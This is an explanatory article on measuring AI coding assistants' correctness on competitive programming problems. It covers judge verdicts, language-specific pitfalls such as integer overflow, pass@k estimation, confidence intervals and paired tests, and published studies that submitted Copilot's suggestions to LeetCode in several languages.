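# Measuring the correctness of AI coding assistants on competitive programming problems in Java, C++, Python and Rust

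## How an automatic judge tests a program, and why the programming language matters

An AI coding assistant is a product that writes code on request. It combines a language model, which produces the text, with software that selects the model's input and handles its output. Researchers often measure such assistants on problems from competitive programming, in which people write short programs to solve well-defined puzzles, usually against the clock. They use these problems mostly for practical reasons. Thousands of them exist, and each has an agreed right answer. The websites that host them also already run a judge, a system that compiles a submitted program, runs it on tests and returns a verdict, so nobody has to read the code.

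Many studies test assistants on the same problems in several programming languages and report the share of accepted programs for each language. The shares usually differ. The assistant may account for part of any difference, but the judge and the rules of the languages can also contribute.

### From completing lines to running code

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting site, launched a preview of its assistant Copilot in June 2021. Copilot used OpenAI's Codex model to suggest whole lines or entire functions based on the code around the cursor (GitHub, 2021). GitHub said the preview worked especially well with Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go, but did not list Java, C++ or Rust. The product went on general sale a year later, still as an editor extension for code completion, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at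 $10/Month* (2022).

Earlier assistants did not run code, so the programmer discovered mistakes such as a misspelt variable only later. In early 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced an "agent mode", in which Copilot reads the errors that a program produces when it runs, changes the code and tries again. It can also propose terminal commands (typed instructions to the computer, such as one to compile a file) and ask the user to run them. Other companies built agents that work entirely in the terminal. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI among them.

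By autumn 2026 this had become an ordinary way to work. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) began with an agent's draft in March, and more than 40% did in September. Copilot no longer refers to one particular model. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports the launch of Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a task.

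A completion assistant's code goes to the judge as written, so a missing bracket stays in the submission. An agent can first compile the program, run it on the examples in the problem statement and fix what fails, but it cannot run the judge's hidden tests.

### One problem, from statement to verdict

LeetCode is a site where programmers practise for job interviews. One of its easier problems uses a code in which each character is either the single bit 0 or one of the pairs 10 and 11. Given a list of bits that ends in 0, the program must decide whether the last character has to be the single bit. In one example from the problem statement, the list is 1, 1, 1, 0 and the answer is false, because the list can only be read as 11 followed by 10.

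The constraints, listed below the examples, are that the list has between 1 and 1,000 entries and every entry is 0 or 1. The input is guaranteed to meet them, so the program doesn't need to handle an empty list or an entry of 7. An experienced reader can also use the constraints to work out how fast the method must be. Comparing every entry with every other takes about a million steps for 1,000 entries, which is very little work for a modern computer, but ten billion steps for 100,000 entries.

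Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, submitted Copilot's suggestions for this and many other problems to LeetCode. Copilot's first C++ suggestion for this problem starts at position 0 and moves along the list, one place after a 0 and two places after a 1. It returns true if it lands exactly on the last entry. On 1, 1, 1, 0 it visits positions 0 and 2, then jumps to 4, past the last entry at position 3, so it returns false. The program passed all 93 of LeetCode's tests, and the verdict was "accepted".

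Those 93 cases are hidden tests, so the solver sees only the printed examples. *List of possible judgements*, published by Kattis, a judge that hosts many university contests, explains why hidden tests are used. Kattis' test cases are typically much larger than the examples, and sometimes only a very carefully built one will make a bad solution fail.

According to Kattis' *How judging works*, the judge first compiles the program, translating the source text into a form the machine can execute. For Python, it only checks the syntax. A program that fails this step gets a compile error. Otherwise, the judge runs the program on the first test, feeds in the input and captures what the program prints. A program that runs too long gets "time limit exceeded", one that crashes gets "runtime error", and one that uses too much memory gets "memory limit exceeded". Kattis also has a verdict for programs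 that print far too much. If the program finishes, the judge checks the output and gives "wrong answer" if it is incorrect. If the output is correct, the judge restarts the program on the next test. The judge stops at the first error and reports it, and accepts a program that passes every test.

The time limit applies to each test separately. Kattis gives the example of a two-second limit and three tests. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds stays within the limit, although its total is nearly five seconds. One that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds fails on the second test. Kattis counts processor time, so splitting the work among several threads does not help a program meet the limit.

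Judging stops at the first error, so a verdict identifies only one fault. A program that gave a wrong answer on test 4 might also have been too slow for test 9. Kattis does not check the output of a program it stops for running too long, so a timeout is not evidence that the answers up to then were right. A table that shows more wrong answers for one language and more timeouts for another therefore counts only the first fault found in each program. LeetCode reports the number of tests passed along with the verdict. For example, one of Copilot's C++ programs for another easy problem got a wrong answer after passing 38 of 129 tests.

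A verdict also doesn't always identify what went wrong. According to Codeflaws, a research dataset of faulty contest programs, the contest site Codeforces explains a runtime error as a program ending with a non-zero return code, perhaps because it read past the end of an array, divided by zero or used a pointer incorrectly. The return code is a number that a program gives the operating system when it ends, and zero means success. On Kattis, a C++ program gets a runtime error if it prints the right answer but returns 1 from its main function, and may get one if it requests too much memory and crashes when the request fails.

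A program can receive a "wrong answer" verdict for an error in how it presents its output as well as for an error in reasoning. For example, under the judging notes for the Hong Kong contest of the ICPC, a competition for university teams, a program that misspells the required word "infinity" receives this verdict. On Kattis, an accepted verdict means that the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell". Accepting a wrong program is called a false acceptance, and no judge that relies on a finite set of tests can rule it out.

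### Filling in a function, or writing the whole program

LeetCode gives the solver a template with an empty function to fill in. In the one-bit character problem, the C++ template contains the line `bool isOneBitCharacter(vector<int>& bits)`, which fixes the function's name, input type and return type. Siroš and colleagues pasted the problem statement above the template as a comment, placed the cursor inside the function and let Copilot complete it. LeetCode passes in the data and checks the returned value.

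The large contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder use the older format, as does Kattis. The solver writes a complete program that reads text from standard input and prints text to standard output. *What is competitive programming?*, a guide for student contestants, states that bare functions are not acceptable and that the output must include a space between two integers when the problem asks for one.

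More can go wrong in the second format, and the risk varies by language. In Python, reading a line of numbers takes one short expression. Rust needs several calls, and the program must explicitly convert the text to numbers and specify what happens if a conversion fails. Java's convenient `Scanner` class is slow enough on large inputs that many contestants avoid it. An assistant's program can therefore use the right algorithm and still fail because of how it reads the input. The function format removes this work and provides some information about types, so a difference between languages on LeetCode may not appear on Codeforces, or vice versa.

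### Four languages under the same judge

C++ and Rust compilers turn a program into machine code before it starts. Java's compiler produces intermediate code, which a virtual machine runs and translates into machine code as it goes. The standard version of Python uses an interpreter, which is often tens of times slower than C++ for long loops of simple arithmetic. If all languages have the same time limit, a correct method can be fast enough in one language and too slow in another.

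Java, C++ and Rust compilers also check types, meaning they check that the program uses each value in a way that suits its kind, such as text or a number. Dividing a word by a number, for example, produces a compile error. Python checks types only when it runs the line, so the same mistake causes a runtime error, or goes undetected if no test makes the program run that line.

Rust adds rules about ownership. Every value has one owner at a time. Assigning a list to a second variable moves it, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the first. A program may lend a value to many readers or to one writer, but not to both at once. These rules are meant to prevent memory faults, but they can also stop a program with a sound algorithm from compiling.

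A loop that goes through a list and appends to that same list on every iteration is a mistake in all four languages, but the outcome differs. Rust's compiler rejects it. Java throws an exception on the next iteration, which results in a runtime error. Python keeps looping until it runs out of time or memory, because the list never ends. In C++, the list may move to a new place in memory while the loop still reads from the old one, and the program's behavior is then unpredictable.

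### Adding up 100,000 numbers

The last property, the size of integers, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a problem gives up to 100,000 whole numbers, each between 1 and 10^9, and asks for their sum. The printed example is 2, 5, 9, with the answer 16. The obvious method, starting a total at zero and adding the numbers one by one, is correct.

The largest possible sum is 100,000 × 10^9 = 10^14. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, which is enough for the sum of two values of 10^9 but not three. Rosetta Code's *Integer overflow* defines an integer overflow as a result that does not fit into the fixed size.

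Java's `int` has 32 bits and its `long` has 64, according to the language specification as printed in O'Reilly's *Primitive Types and Values*. CERT's *NUM00-J. Detect or prevent integer overflow* warns programmers that, under the specification, the built-in integer operators do not indicate overflow in any way. A total that exceeds the top of the range wraps round to the bottom. For example, adding 10^9 three times in an `int` gives −1,294,967,296, and the program keeps running.

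In C++, `int` has 32 bits on the usual judges. *Expressions*, a chapter of the standard's working draft, makes the behaviour undefined when a result overflows the range of its type. The standard then places no requirements on the program, and a compiler may assume that overflow never happens. *Arithmetic operators*, a reference page for olympiad contestants on olympiads.ru, lists wrapping as one possible outcome, and in a simple loop it is the likely one. Some compiler options make the program stop on overflow instead.

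Rust has both behaviours, depending on the build. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* requires debug builds, which programmers use while testing, to panic (stop with an error message) on overflow. Other builds may panic or wrap. In practice, release builds, which the compiler optimises for speed, wrap silently, according to *Integer operations* by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Programmers can also switch on overflow checks separately, according to the Rust compiler's documentation, so a judge's build settings determine the verdict on a program that overflows.

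Python's integers grow as needed. Here is the same loop in each language, on a hidden test with 100,000 copies of 10^9:

| Language | How the total starts | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | `int total = 0;` | prints 276447232 | wrong answer |
| C++ | `int total = 0;` | undefined; probably prints 276447232 | probably wrong answer |
| Rust, debug build | `let mut total: i32 = 0;` | panics at the third addition | runtime error |
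| Rust, release build | `let mut total: i32 = 0;` | prints 276447232 | wrong answer |
| Python | `total = 0` | prints 100000000000000 | accepted |

The wrong result is positive and looks reasonable. Changing one type fixes it, to `long` in Java, `long long` in C++ or `i64` in Rust, all of which can hold values above 9 × 10^18. The assistant has to read the constraints and multiply the limits to see that this change is needed. An agent that only runs the printed example gets 16 in every language and does not notice the error. If none of the hidden tests has a sum above 2,147,483,647, all of these programs pass.

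Python's advantage is specific to this problem. If a task needs a hundred million simple steps and the time limit is two seconds, a C++ program will normally finish in time, but a plain Python loop will not.

### What people want to know from such tests

To find out which of two assistants is better, a buyer has to test both on the same problems, in the same language and with the same judge. The choice of language still affects the comparison. On the summing problem, an assistant that ignores the constraints fails in Java but passes in Python, so only the Java test distinguishes it from an assistant that takes them into account.

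A developer who already has an assistant may ask which language is safer to request. The relevant measure is the language gap, the difference in one assistant's correctness rate between two languages on the same problems. The table above shows such a gap, even though every row uses the same algorithm. The gap matters to the developer because the Python program works and the Java program does not. But it is not evidence that the model knows Python better than Java. Studies make this stronger claim when they attribute a gap to the amount of training code in each language.

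A pass rate of, say, 75% describes a batch of programs on a batch of problems, so it doesn't show whether one particular Java program is correct. Someone checking that program would learn more by multiplying 100,000 by 10^9 to get the largest possible total, and then checking whether the code declares the total as a `long` or as an `int`, which is too small to hold it.

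## How correctness rates are calculated and compared

A judge gives one verdict per program, and researchers combine hundreds of verdicts into a rate. They can do this in several ways, which can give quite different rates for the same programs.

### Four measures of success

Suppose an assistant offers three programs for one problem, and the judge has ten hidden tests. The first program passes 8 tests, the second passes all 10 and the third passes 4. The first-suggestion rate is the share of problems for which the judge accepts the assistant's top-ranked program, so this problem counts as a failure. The any-suggestion rate is the share for which the judge accepts at least one program, however many the assistant offered, so this problem counts as a success. The mean share of tests passed is 22 out of 30, or 73%. Pass@k is the estimated probability that at least one of k independently sampled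 programs is accepted, averaged over problems. If the three programs are independent samples, pass@1 for this problem is one third.

The mean share of tests passed gives partial credit to programs that don't work. In the summing problem, a Java program with an `int` total passes every test whose sum fits into 32 bits. If 19 of 20 tests are like that, this incorrect program scores 95%. The share also depends on the order of the tests if the judge stops at the first error. The Copilot program that LeetCode stopped after 38 of 129 tests might have passed many of the remaining ones.

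*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, avoided this measure. It explains that the paper introducing APPS, an earlier collection of coding problems, had reported the measure only to reduce noise, because so few programs passed all the tests.

The first-suggestion rate and pass@1 both use one program per problem, but pass@1 describes a random sample, while an assistant may generate many programs and show the most promising one first. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems. A single sample from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of them. When they generated 100 samples and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability per token (a token is a short piece of text), the figure rose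 to 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples passed the tests. Someone completing code in an editor has no such tests, so they could reach 77.5% only if they could recognise the right program by reading.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to generate exactly k programs per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes. Chen and colleagues found this method too noisy, so they generated more than k programs per problem (n = 200 for values of k up to 100) and counted the number c that passed.

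Their estimator treats the n programs like balls in a bag. Someone draws k of them without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In C(n − c, k) of these draws, every program is a rejected one. The chance that a draw contains at least one accepted program is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs are rejected, every draw includes an accepted one, so the value is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the mean of these values over all problems.

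With n = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 252 possible draws, of which 21 contain only rejected programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. With 200 samples, the numbers of draws are very large, so the code that Chen and colleagues published multiplies fractions instead. In the small example, the chance of drawing five rejected programs is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083.

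Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler calculation from the observed success rate of 0.3, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.832, is biased and gives too low a value on average. It treats each program as if it were put back in the bag after being drawn, so the same rejected program can come up several times.

This may seem odd, because a model that succeeds exactly 30% of the time really does have a 0.832 chance of succeeding within five attempts. But 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true rate of 30% will sometimes get 1 program in 10 accepted and sometimes 5:

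| Accepted out of 10 | Chance of this result | Pass@5, Chen and colleagues' formula | Pass@5, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.992 |
| Weighted average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The formula's estimate is too high when 3 or more programs pass and too low when 2 or fewer do, but its average equals the true value. The shortcut's estimate equals the true value when 3 of the 10 programs pass, but its average is 0.760, which is too low.

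The formula is unbiased because the n programs are independent samples from the same model, so any k of them make a fair trial of k attempts. If p is the model's true success rate on the problem, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over every possible group of k, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues proved this algebraically by weighting the failure term C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) by the probability that exactly i programs pass, C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), and summing over i. The three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, which add up to 1.

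The bias matters most when studies use different numbers of samples. For the 30% model, the shortcut gives 0.760 on average with 10 samples and 0.828 with 200, so a model can look better just because it was sampled more often. Such differences in sample numbers are common. For example, *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluation of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 samples for open models and 20 for those available only through a company's interface. The unbiased formula makes the two sets of results comparable, although estimates from 20 samples are still noisier. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, improves small-sample estimates for each problem by using the results on all problems.

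Correctness rates also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. The higher temperature helps pass@100 because a more varied set of programs is more likely to include a correct one. A study that measures both rates at a single temperature therefore understates at least one of them.

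### The best of five and the average of five

In *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2023) used two simpler measures. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to solve each LeetCode problem in Python five times. TOP-5 counts a problem as solved if any of the five programs passes all the tests, and AVG-5 is the average success rate of the five. They chose five because, according to a survey they cite, most developers won't look at more than five suggestions.

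Both are special cases of pass@k. With n = 5, the formula for pass@5 gives 1 if any program passes and 0 otherwise, which is TOP-5, and pass@1 is c/5, which is AVG-5. Here are the results on problems from 2016 to 2020, with 40 problems at each level:

| Difficulty | TOP-5 | AVG-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% (40 of 40) | 95% |
| Medium | 98% (39 of 40) | 80% |
| Hard | 65% (26 of 40) | 43% |

ChatGPT gets two in three hard problems right if a user asks five times and can tell which program is correct, but it gets most of them wrong if the user asks only once.

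The hard problems also show why pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. If every hard problem had a 43% success rate, ChatGPT would solve 1 − 0.57^5, or 94%, of them within five attempts. It actually solved 65%. It failed all five times on 14 problems, while about two thirds of its attempts at the other 26 succeeded. Extra attempts help mainly with problems that a model solves some of the time.

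### Three choices that can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, an assistant attempts the same 100 problems in Java and Python. It produces one program per problem in Java, and in Python it produces three for each of 92 problems and none for the other 8.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved by the first program | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Medium problems solved by the first program | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
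| Hard problems solved by the first program | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All problems solved by the first program | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| All problems solved by any program | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Missing outputs | 0 | 8 |

The pooled rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. By this measure, Java leads Python by 70% to 66%. The level-averaged rate is the unweighted mean of the rates for easy, medium and hard problems. Java's rates of 90%, 50% and 10% average 50%, while Python's rates of 80%, 50% and 30% average 53%, which puts Python ahead. Averaging by level gives the ten hard problems as much weight as the sixty easy ones, so the two extra hard problems solved in Python outweigh the six extra easy ones solved in Java. LeetCode labels every problem easy, medium or hard, so a reader with the counts for each level can calculate both rates for Copilot.

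Both rates are valid. The pooled rate suits a user whose problems have the same mix of difficulty as the sample. The level-averaged rate depends less on how many easy problems the researchers included, but each problem in the smallest group has a large effect on it. Publishing the rate for each level lets readers apply their own weights.

A missing output is a problem for which the assistant produced no program. Counting the 8 missing Python outputs as failures gives a correctness rate of 66 out of 100, or 66%. Excluding them gives 66 out of 92, or 72%, which is higher than Java's 70% even though the number of solved Python problems is the same. For a user, a missing output is a failure. Someone studying the quality of the programs produced might reasonably leave missing outputs out, provided they report how many there were.

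The way a study counts outputs that contain no usable code can change a model's score considerably. In *Code Generation with Small Language Models*, Souza, Gheyi and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models for three Python programs for each of 280 problems and submitted the programs to Codeforces. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 35.5% of the outputs were explanations or fragments that they could not submit as code, which they classified as "Not Answered". The model's pass@1 was 15.5% with these counted as failures and would have been about 24% without them.

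Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse the order. In the invented data, Python's any-suggestion rate is 75% and Java's is 70%, but Python had up to three attempts per problem and Java had one. Sometimes the extra attempts are less obvious. Chen and colleagues, in one test on the introductory APPS problems, generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement, and calculated pass@1 from the remaining programs. This raised pass@1 from 4.1% to 22.8%. Both figures describe a single submission, but the higher one relied on up to 1,000 attempts per problem. An agent that tests its code on the examples before submitting has a similar advantage over a completion assistant.

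### How uncertain a rate is

When researchers rerun a model on the same problems, its correctness rate usually changes slightly because the model writes different programs. The rate also changes when they choose different problems of the same kind, because some are harder than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first effect prediction noise and the second data noise.

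The spread between repeated runs shows only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model repeats its own answers exactly on every run, that consistency is no evidence that the second is better, because the choice of questions alone gives the number of correct answers a standard deviation of about 5. Wang criticises published benchmarks whose error bars come only from repeated runs.

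The usual measure of total uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on an unlimited supply of similar problems. For problems that are simply solved or not solved, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here s is the measured rate and n is now the number of problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew new sets of problems many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

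Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, the best of the five small models in Souza and colleagues' study, solved 178 of the 280 problems (63.6%) in Python within three attempts. The standard error is √(0.636 × 0.364 / 280) = 0.029, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 69%. The formula assumes that the problems were drawn at random, but Souza and colleagues took 20 popular problems at each of 14 difficulty ratings. The interval is therefore approximate and applies only to popular problems with that spread of difficulty.

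Repeated attempts at each problem reduce prediction noise but not data noise. In Miller's example, the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Making two attempts per problem instead of one then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and making four reduces it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more problems. Researchers also can't treat five attempts at 100 problems as 500 independent results. They have to average the attempts at each problem, then apply the general form of the formula to the 100 averages.

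The formula is unreliable for small groups. In the invented data, solving 1 of 10 hard problems in Java gives an interval from −9% to 29%, but a rate cannot be negative. If the assistant had solved none, the interval would have had no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that always stays between 0 and 1. The Wilson interval is 2% to 40% for Java's 1 in 10 and 11% to 60% for Python's 3 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the hard problems give very little evidence about which language is better, although they decided the level-averaged ranking. For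 Phi-4's 280 problems, the Wilson interval is almost identical to the simple one.

NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark itself or "generalized" accuracy beyond it. Data noise matters to someone who wants to know how well a model writes Python, but not to someone who cares only about these 280 problems.

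### Comparing two languages problem by problem

Souza and colleagues also had Phi-4 solve the 280 problems in C++, changing only the language in the prompt. Its pass@3 was 63.6% in Python and 61.1% in C++, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The intervals around these two rates are each about 11 points wide and overlap for most of their width.

But separate intervals throw away useful information. Both rates come from the same problems, so an unusually hard selection lowers both and largely cancels out in the difference. Comparing the results for each problem shows where they part:

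| | Solved in C++ | Not solved in C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python | 143 | 35 |
| Not solved in Python | 28 | 74 |

Phi-4 got the same result in Python and C++ on 217 problems, so the whole gap between the languages comes from the other 63. It solved 35 of these only in Python and 28 only in C++. If neither language had an advantage, Phi-4 would be equally likely to solve each of the 63 only in Python or only in C++.

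McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompts on one set of coding problems, again because each problem has a result under both conditions. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are now the two counts of disagreement. For Phi-4 this is (35 − 28)² / 63 = 49/63 = 0.78. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Phi-4's value is far below that threshold, so chance could easily produce the gap. With 63 disagreements, the split would have had to be at least 40 to 23, a gap of about 6 points, to pass the threshold.

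An exact calculation is safer when there are few disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes a comparison on 20 cases in which one method alone is right on 8 and the other alone is right on 1. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or 3.9%. The approximate formula gives about 2%, which overstates the evidence. For Phi-4, the exact chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 28 is about 45%.

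From the same table, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points when calculated from the paired results, while ignoring the pairing gives 4.1 points. The paired 95% interval runs from −3 to +8 points, so Phi-4 may do several points better in Python, or slightly worse. Wang found that when comparing models, the standard error of a difference is usually close to that of a single rate. This also holds for the comparison between languages here, where the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and a single rate has one of 2.9.

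A sample of 280 problems is too small to measure a gap this narrow, so a result within chance does not show that the two languages are equally good. By Miller's sample-size formula, a study with the same rate of disagreement would need about 2,800 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.5 points.

Similar totals in Python and C++ do not mean that Phi-4 solves the same problems in both languages. The Python and C++ programs together solved 206 problems, or 73.6%, compared with 63.6% for Python alone, and Souza and colleagues therefore recommend using several languages. The comparison is not quite fair, because the combined figure is based on six programs per problem instead of three. The Python rate rose from 48.3% with one attempt to 58.8% with two and 63.6% with three, so three more Python attempts would probably have solved some further problems too. Two separate Python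 runs would also differ on some problems, and without a second run it is impossible to tell how many of the 63 differences between Python and C++ are due to the language.

Phi-4 solved slightly more problems in Python than in C++, but C++'s speed probably explains some of the 28 problems it solved only in C++. Of those 28, 25 had a difficulty rating above 1500, and the failed Python submissions for them included 12 that ran out of time. Souza and colleagues also found three problems on which a sound Python method was too slow. When they asked Phi-4 to rewrite these programs in C++, two of the three passed.

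### Comparing several languages at once

Four languages make six pairs. If a study tests each pair at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 30%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses the same problem for language models and proposes a single statistical model of all the scores instead of separate tests. A simpler remedy is Holm's procedure. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers it and corrects for all the comparisons, whether or not the researcher reports them. The procedure orders the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The smallest must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that fails.

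When results for all languages are combined into a single score, they can't be treated as independent. One hundred problems in four languages give 400 results, but a problem that is hard in Java is usually hard in Rust too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat all versions of a problem as one group. Miller calculated these for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions translated into several human languages, for a total of 2,500. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, while the ordinary formula, which treats all 2,500 questions as independent, gave 0.86, about half as much.

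## GitHub Copilot's suggestions submitted to LeetCode

Between 2022 and 2025, four groups of researchers published studies that submitted Copilot's programs to LeetCode and compared the results by language. All four found a higher correctness rate for Java than for Python. Siroš and colleagues, who compared Java, C++, Python and Rust, said the weak Python result surprised them most. Copilot's model was trained on public code from GitHub, where Python had been among the most popular languages for a decade.

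GitHub has since changed the models behind Copilot, so these rates describe only earlier versions. The published counts are still useful because they show how much of the gap came from wrong Python programs and how much from Copilot producing no program.

### The first two tests

Nguyen and Nadi (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, picked 33 LeetCode problems at random: 4 easy, 17 medium and 12 hard. They asked Copilot to solve each one in four languages and submitted the top suggestion to LeetCode by hand. LeetCode accepted 19 programs in Java (58%), 14 in Python (42%), 13 in C (39%) and 9 in JavaScript (27%). The Python figure was close to the 43% GitHub reported from its own tests of Copilot's first attempts. For 23 of the 33 problems, LeetCode accepted a program in at least one language.

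With so few problems, chance could have produced most of these gaps. Copilot solved seven problems in Java but not in Python, and two in Python but not in Java. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time. The widest gap, between Java and JavaScript, comes from a split of 12 to 2. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 1.3%, which is above the 0.83% threshold that Holm's correction sets for the smallest of six p-values.

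Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, used 300 of the problems that LeetCode's users liked most, 100 at each difficulty level. They sent their requests directly to the service behind the editor, then submitted one program per problem in each of six languages. LeetCode accepted 46.3% of the programs in Java, 45.3% in C++, 44.3% in C#, 37.3% in JavaScript, 33.7% in Python and 18.7% in C. The 12.6-point gap between Java and Python is more than three times its standard error, even when calculated without pairing the results, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

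### Over 50,000 submissions

Siroš and colleagues automated the whole process. They used all 1,760 LeetCode problems that were free to view, were available in at least one of their four languages and needed only one function. For each problem and language, a script created a file with the problem statement and LeetCode's template and opened it in Visual Studio Code.

Copilot had no interface that other programs could call, so the script simulated pressing Ctrl+Enter, the shortcut that opens a list of suggestions, and copied the list into a file. It then inserted each suggestion into the template and submitted it. If Copilot offered nothing after five attempts, the script skipped the problem, and Siroš and colleagues excluded it from that language's results. LeetCode limits how often an account can submit, so they switched between several accounts, but the submissions still took two months.

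These are their any-suggestion rates, so one accepted program per problem was enough:

| | Java | C++ | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.6% of 443 | 91.6% of 443 | 83.7% of 368 | 89.5% of 438 |
| Medium | 78.9% of 872 | 77.3% of 881 | 68.3% of 672 | 66.5% of 809 |
| Hard | 56.4% of 420 | 51.1% of 427 | 48.8% of 244 | 30.7% of 264 |
| Problems with no suggestion | 5 | 7 | 469 | 246 |

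Copilot does almost as well in Rust as in Java and C++ on easy problems, but far worse on hard ones. Siroš and colleagues classed most of the failures as "partially correct", meaning that at least one suggestion passed some of the tests. In Java, 375 of the 404 unsolved problems were in this category. The standard is weak, because a program can meet it by passing a single test.

Copilot's ranking of its suggestions was not very reliable. For medium problems in Rust, LeetCode accepted 320 of the first suggestions and 361 of the second, although Copilot offered a second suggestion for five fewer problems. For hard problems in Rust, it accepted 15% of first suggestions and 30% of ninth suggestions. The comparison for hard problems is less fair, because Copilot offered nine suggestions for only 76 of the 264 problems, and those may have been easier for it. Trying all the suggestions raised the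 number of solved problems in every language, including from 1,040 to 1,331 in Java and from 682 to 1,011 in Rust.

LeetCode also labels problems by topic. Across the four languages, Copilot solved between 70% and 76% of the problems in the three largest topics, arrays, strings and mathematics. Bucket sort, which sorts items by first dividing them into groups, had the highest rate, at 23 out of 24, but those 24 results come from only six problems, each in four languages.

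Copilot had its lowest success rate on trees (branching data structures), solving 27 of 79 problems (34%). LeetCode often explains tree problems with a drawing. Copilot could not read images at the time, so the script left them out, and Siroš and colleagues suspect that this explains the low rate. They did not compare problems with and without drawings. The tree problems were also harder than average, but difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because Copilot solved 51% of the problems on topological sorting (putting tasks in an order that respects their dependencies), which were about as hard on average.

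### Did Copilot write faster code than people?

LeetCode ranks each accepted program's running time and memory use against those of other accepted programs for the same problem. A runtime percentile of 70 means that the program ran faster than about 70% of them. Copilot's accepted programs had an average runtime percentile of 73 in Java and Rust, 63 in C++ and 60 in Python. Their average memory percentiles were between 53 and 62. When Siroš and colleagues counted only the best result for each problem, the average runtime percentile rose to 77 in Python and to between 86 and 88 in the other languages. Because all of these averages are above 50, they concluded that Copilot generally writes more efficient code than the average human.

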